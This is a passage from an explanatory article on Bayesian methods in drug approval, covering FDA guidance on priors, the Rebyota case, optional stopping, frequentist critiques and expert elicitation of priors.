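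When a company borrows evidence, the FDA may agree to judge the trial by its performance averaged over a prior. To calculate this, the company can simulate true effects from one prior, called the design prior, and analyse the simulated trials with another. If true effects followed the sceptical prior, under which half of all drugs do no good, about 5.6% of the drugs approved using the enthusiastic prior would be useless or harmful, compared with 2.2% using the flat prior. The FDA advises against measuring how much a prior borrows by the error rate for a useless drug, because this evaluates a prior that assumes an effect as if there were none. A sceptic could fairly answer that the trial was meant to find out whether there is an effect.

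The FDA also describes sceptical priors as an option, though it says they have not been standard practice. In a trial that may stop early, a sceptical prior makes it harder for a few lucky early results to lead to approval, which keeps the error rate down without a separate rule for each look at the data. A pragmatist would recognise this as a prior chosen purely for how it performs, since this use doesn't depend on anybody doubting the drug.

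### Rebyota

In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a preparation of gut bacteria from donated stool that helps prevent repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea. The FDA's briefing document explains why the evidence for it depended on an informative prior. The company, Rebiotix, had planned two late-stage trials of about 300 patients each. It struggled to recruit for the first, which it blamed on the FDA's decision to let doctors give stool transplants outside the usual rules for experimental treatments. It then proposed to run only one such trial and combine it with an earlier, smaller one, using a model that gave the earlier trial more weight when the two trials' results agreed.

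| | Success on Rebyota | Success on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial | 25 of 39 (64%) | 19 of 43 (44%) |
| Late-stage trial | 126 of 177 (71%) | 53 of 85 (62%) |
| Combined estimate for the late-stage trial | 71% | 57% |

The combined analysis gave a probability of 0.991 that Rebyota was better than placebo. The FDA and the company had agreed that passing 0.9993 would be equivalent to two successful trials and passing 0.975 to one, so Rebyota met only the lower threshold. With flat priors and the late-stage trial alone, the probability would have been about 0.92, below both thresholds. Borrowing from the earlier trial hardly changed the estimate for Rebyota. It mainly lowered the estimate for the placebo, from 62% to 57%, because placebo patients had done badly in that trial.

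Fixing the prior in advance did not settle every detail. The company's planned analysis used preliminary data from the earlier trial that wrongly left out six patients. During its review, the FDA asked for a new analysis with the two trials' definitions aligned. The planned analysis gave 0.986 and the new one gave 0.991, so the conclusion was the same.

The FDA's outside advisers voted 13 to 4 that the data supported effectiveness. The *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2022) record that some members worried about how robust the Bayesian result was because the trial was small. Others found it persuasive enough given how serious the disease is and how hard recruitment had been. A disease's seriousness is not evidence that a drug works, so those members were in effect arguing for a lower threshold, as Lindley would have advised.

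### Stopping when the results look good

Investigators who watch the results come in can choose when to stop, and a company would like to stop when its drug is ahead. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued that this is not a problem for Bayesians. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with effects drawn from the prior. Each ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or until it had 25 observations. Among the experiments that ended at any given odds, real effects and null effects occurred in about that proportion. This happens because whether an experiment stops depends only on its data, so the stopping rule multiplies the probability of those data by the same factor under both hypotheses, and the factor cancels from the odds.

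De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated the simulations but drew the data from one fixed, plausible effect of 0.3 standard deviations. They used a popular default prior that gives high probability to enormous effects, which few researchers expect. The reported odds were somewhat off with a fixed sample size and badly off with optional stopping, where the odds were much too high in experiments that stopped early.

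A calculation in Rouder's simplest case shows why. His prior for the effect is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data have a standard deviation of 1. After five observations, the odds in favour of an effect reach 10 to 1 if the average is 1.24 or -1.24. If the real effect is 0.3, such data are only 2.6 times as probable as they would be with no effect. After 25 observations, an average of 0.57 in either direction gives the same 10 to 1 odds, but such data are 11.8 times as probable under the real effect as under no effect. The early odds are too high because the prior puts too much weight on effects larger than the real one, and stopping as soon as the odds reach 10 to 1 selects these early results.

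So Rouder's guarantee holds for people who expect effects to be spread as their prior says. For a proper prior chosen for convenience, it is still mathematically true, but it describes an average over a spread of effects that nobody expects. Some default priors rule out the simulation because they change with the design. De Heide and Grünwald give the example of a fertiliser experiment planned with 40 pots, whose standard prior depends on the doses in all the pots. A researcher who looks at the results after 23 pots cannot tell whether to use the prior for 23 pots or for 40. One kind of convenient prior does keep the stronger guarantee. With the prior 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation that both hypotheses share, the odds stay accurate whatever the true σ is.

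A frequentist guarantee also still holds in some cases. When the null hypothesis is a single point and is true, the Bayes factor against it starts at 1, and its expected value after the next observation always equals its current value. Its average when the experiment stops is therefore at most 1, so it reaches 20 in at most one experiment in twenty, however often the researcher looks at the data. This is true for any fixed prior on the effect. De Heide and Grünwald find that the guarantee extends to the default test for comparing averages but fails for the default test of whether two groups differ in a yes-or-no outcome.

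The guarantee does not cover a drug company that keeps checking its data until the probability of benefit passes 0.975. With a flat prior and five evenly spaced looks, a useless drug would pass at some point in about 7% of trials, compared with 2.5% for a single look. The sceptical prior makes early approval much harder because it requires an estimate 3.8 standard errors from zero at the first look, compared with 2.45 at the last.

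### Does the posterior mean anything?

De Heide and Grünwald conclude that default priors are tools at least as much as beliefs, and should come with instructions about which inferences they are good for. They proposed a bet to several Bayesians who use Jeffreys' prior to test whether a coin is fair. The bettor wins 11 cents if the coin's chance of heads is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and pays 100 cents if it is within 0.01 of one half. Under Jeffreys' prior the first event is ten times as probable as the second, so the bet is slightly favourable, but most of them refused it.

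Frequentist critics ask what a posterior built on such a prior can mean. Deborah Mayo has pressed the question for years, partly in work with the statistician David Cox. If a prior states a belief, the posterior is a revised belief, and if it describes how often true effects of each size occur, the posterior is a frequency. A prior adopted by convention does neither, and a flat one may also be improper. In the drug trial, the flat prior gives a posterior probability of 0.977, which is 1 minus the one-sided p-value of 0.023, so calling it the probability that the drug works makes a stronger claim from the same information.

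Mayo's standard is that data support a claim only if the method would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. By that standard the enthusiastic prior looks worst, because it gives the highest probability of benefit, 0.994, and the rule that uses it approves useless drugs most often.

The best-known reply is called *calibrated Bayes*, which Box and the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little developed from 1980 onwards. They use Bayes' theorem to draw conclusions within a model, and frequentist reasoning to decide whether the model deserves trust. Box expressed the division of labour in a formula. For data y and parameter θ, the model and prior together give

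p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) × p(y).

The first factor on the right is the posterior, which the analyst uses to estimate θ. The second is the prior predictive distribution. If it gives the observed data a surprisingly low probability, something in the model or the prior is wrong. Rubin added that an analyst should want 95% intervals that contain the truth about 95% of the time in repeated use. Little developed the combination into a general programme.

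This partly answers Mayo, since the posterior then implies a claim about performance that can be false. But the drug trial shows how little Box's check can reveal about a single prior. The check rejects neither the sceptical prior nor the enthusiastic one. The sceptical prior predicts estimates centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the observed −0.30 is only 1.2 standard deviations away, and the enthusiastic prior predicted −0.30 exactly.

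How often the 95% intervals contain the true effect also depends on which drugs one averages over. Intervals from the sceptical prior contain it 98.6% of the time if the drug does nothing, 91% if its true log hazard ratio is −0.30, and 58% if it is −0.60. The average is 95% only if true effects are distributed as the prior assumes. Van Zwet and colleagues could claim 95% on average because they estimated their prior from the spread of effects in past trials. A regulator that adopts a sceptical prior to be cautious cannot claim this, and has to defend the prior by its error rates.

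Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, gives a similar warning in response to the FDA's endorsement of Bayesian methods. Oke wants priors to be based on published research instead of the opinion of single experts, and every analysis with an informative prior to be accompanied by a reference analysis without it. He also suggests translating the prior into equivalent data and examining the source of those data as critically as the trial's own data. In the example, someone would have to say where the enthusiast's 100 deaths came from.

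### How far experts disagree

Asking several experts is one way to keep any single party from choosing the prior. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, measured how much difference the choice of expert makes. They asked six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam what "small-to-medium" effects look like in their fields, on a scale where 1 is a difference of one standard deviation. Each psychologist placed virtual chips on a grid of possible values, and software fitted a curve that the psychologist could adjust.

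The effect size that the six experts considered most probable ranged from 0.1, for a social psychologist, to 0.6, for a cognitive neuroscientist. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, yet three of the six put more than 70% of their probability above 0.5. All six had been told to assume that the effect existed and was positive, so experts who doubted that there was an effect would presumably differ more. But the six worked in different fields and were not asked about one particular experiment, which may explain some of their disagreement.

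Suppose a study with about 90 people in each of two groups finds a difference of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.15. Under the social psychologist's prior, the data are about twice as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Under the neuroscientist's prior, they are nearly five times as probable if there is none, because that expert expected a much larger difference. Such reversals occur only when the result fits one expert's expectations much better than the other's. Stefan and colleagues applied all six priors, together with the usual defaults, to 1,710 published tests, and concluded that the priors change the Bayes factor but not necessarily the qualitative conclusion.

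Trial designers who consult experts have to decide how to combine their opinions. For a trial in juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare muscle and skin disease of children, *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial* describes private interviews followed by a meeting to seek a consensus. In *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution*, the organisers of a trial in infants with bronchiolitis averaged the individual priors with equal weights. They also excluded doctors heavily involved in the trial, such as those leading it at a hospital, which deals directly with conflicting interests.

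Even when the regulator averages its advisers' priors, its decision can depend on who is on the panel. In the drug trial, if it gives equal weight to the priors of one sceptic and one enthusiast, the probability of benefit is 0.978 and the drug passes. If a second sceptic joins them, the probability falls to 0.970 and the drug fails.

### Publishing the likelihood

The investigators can also leave the prior to the reader. In the drug trial, the likelihood is summarised by the estimate of −0.30 and its standard error of 0.15, and anyone can put these into the formula above with their own prior. The investigators can help by working out which priors would change the decision. Every prior centred on no effect with a standard deviation below 0.74 leads to refusal. A prior that wide gives a 95% probability that the hazard ratio lies between about 0.23 and 4.3, a far wider range than most doctors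 would think plausible. Approval therefore depends on having almost no opinion about the drug beforehand, or a favourable one.

For Rebyota, a reader could use the eight counts from the two trials to repeat the analysis with more or less borrowing. Most models are harder to reanalyze. When a likelihood depends on dozens of unknowns, investigators cannot print it in a table, and a reader interested in one unknown needs a prior for the others too. Investigators can share the data and code, but few doctors would use them. As a compromise, the FDA asks companies that borrow outside evidence to report the results under several priors with different degrees of borrowing.

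Even when the likelihood is published, the regulator must approve the drug or refuse it for everyone, so it has to adopt one prior and one threshold, or an error rate that replaces them. The likelihood also omits the stopping rule, which a frequentist reader needs. An estimate two standard errors from zero has the same likelihood whether the investigators looked at the data once or planned up to five looks and stopped at the first that favoured the drug. Someone who sincerely holds a prior can ignore this difference, but a regulator that cares how often it approves useless drugs has to take it into account.
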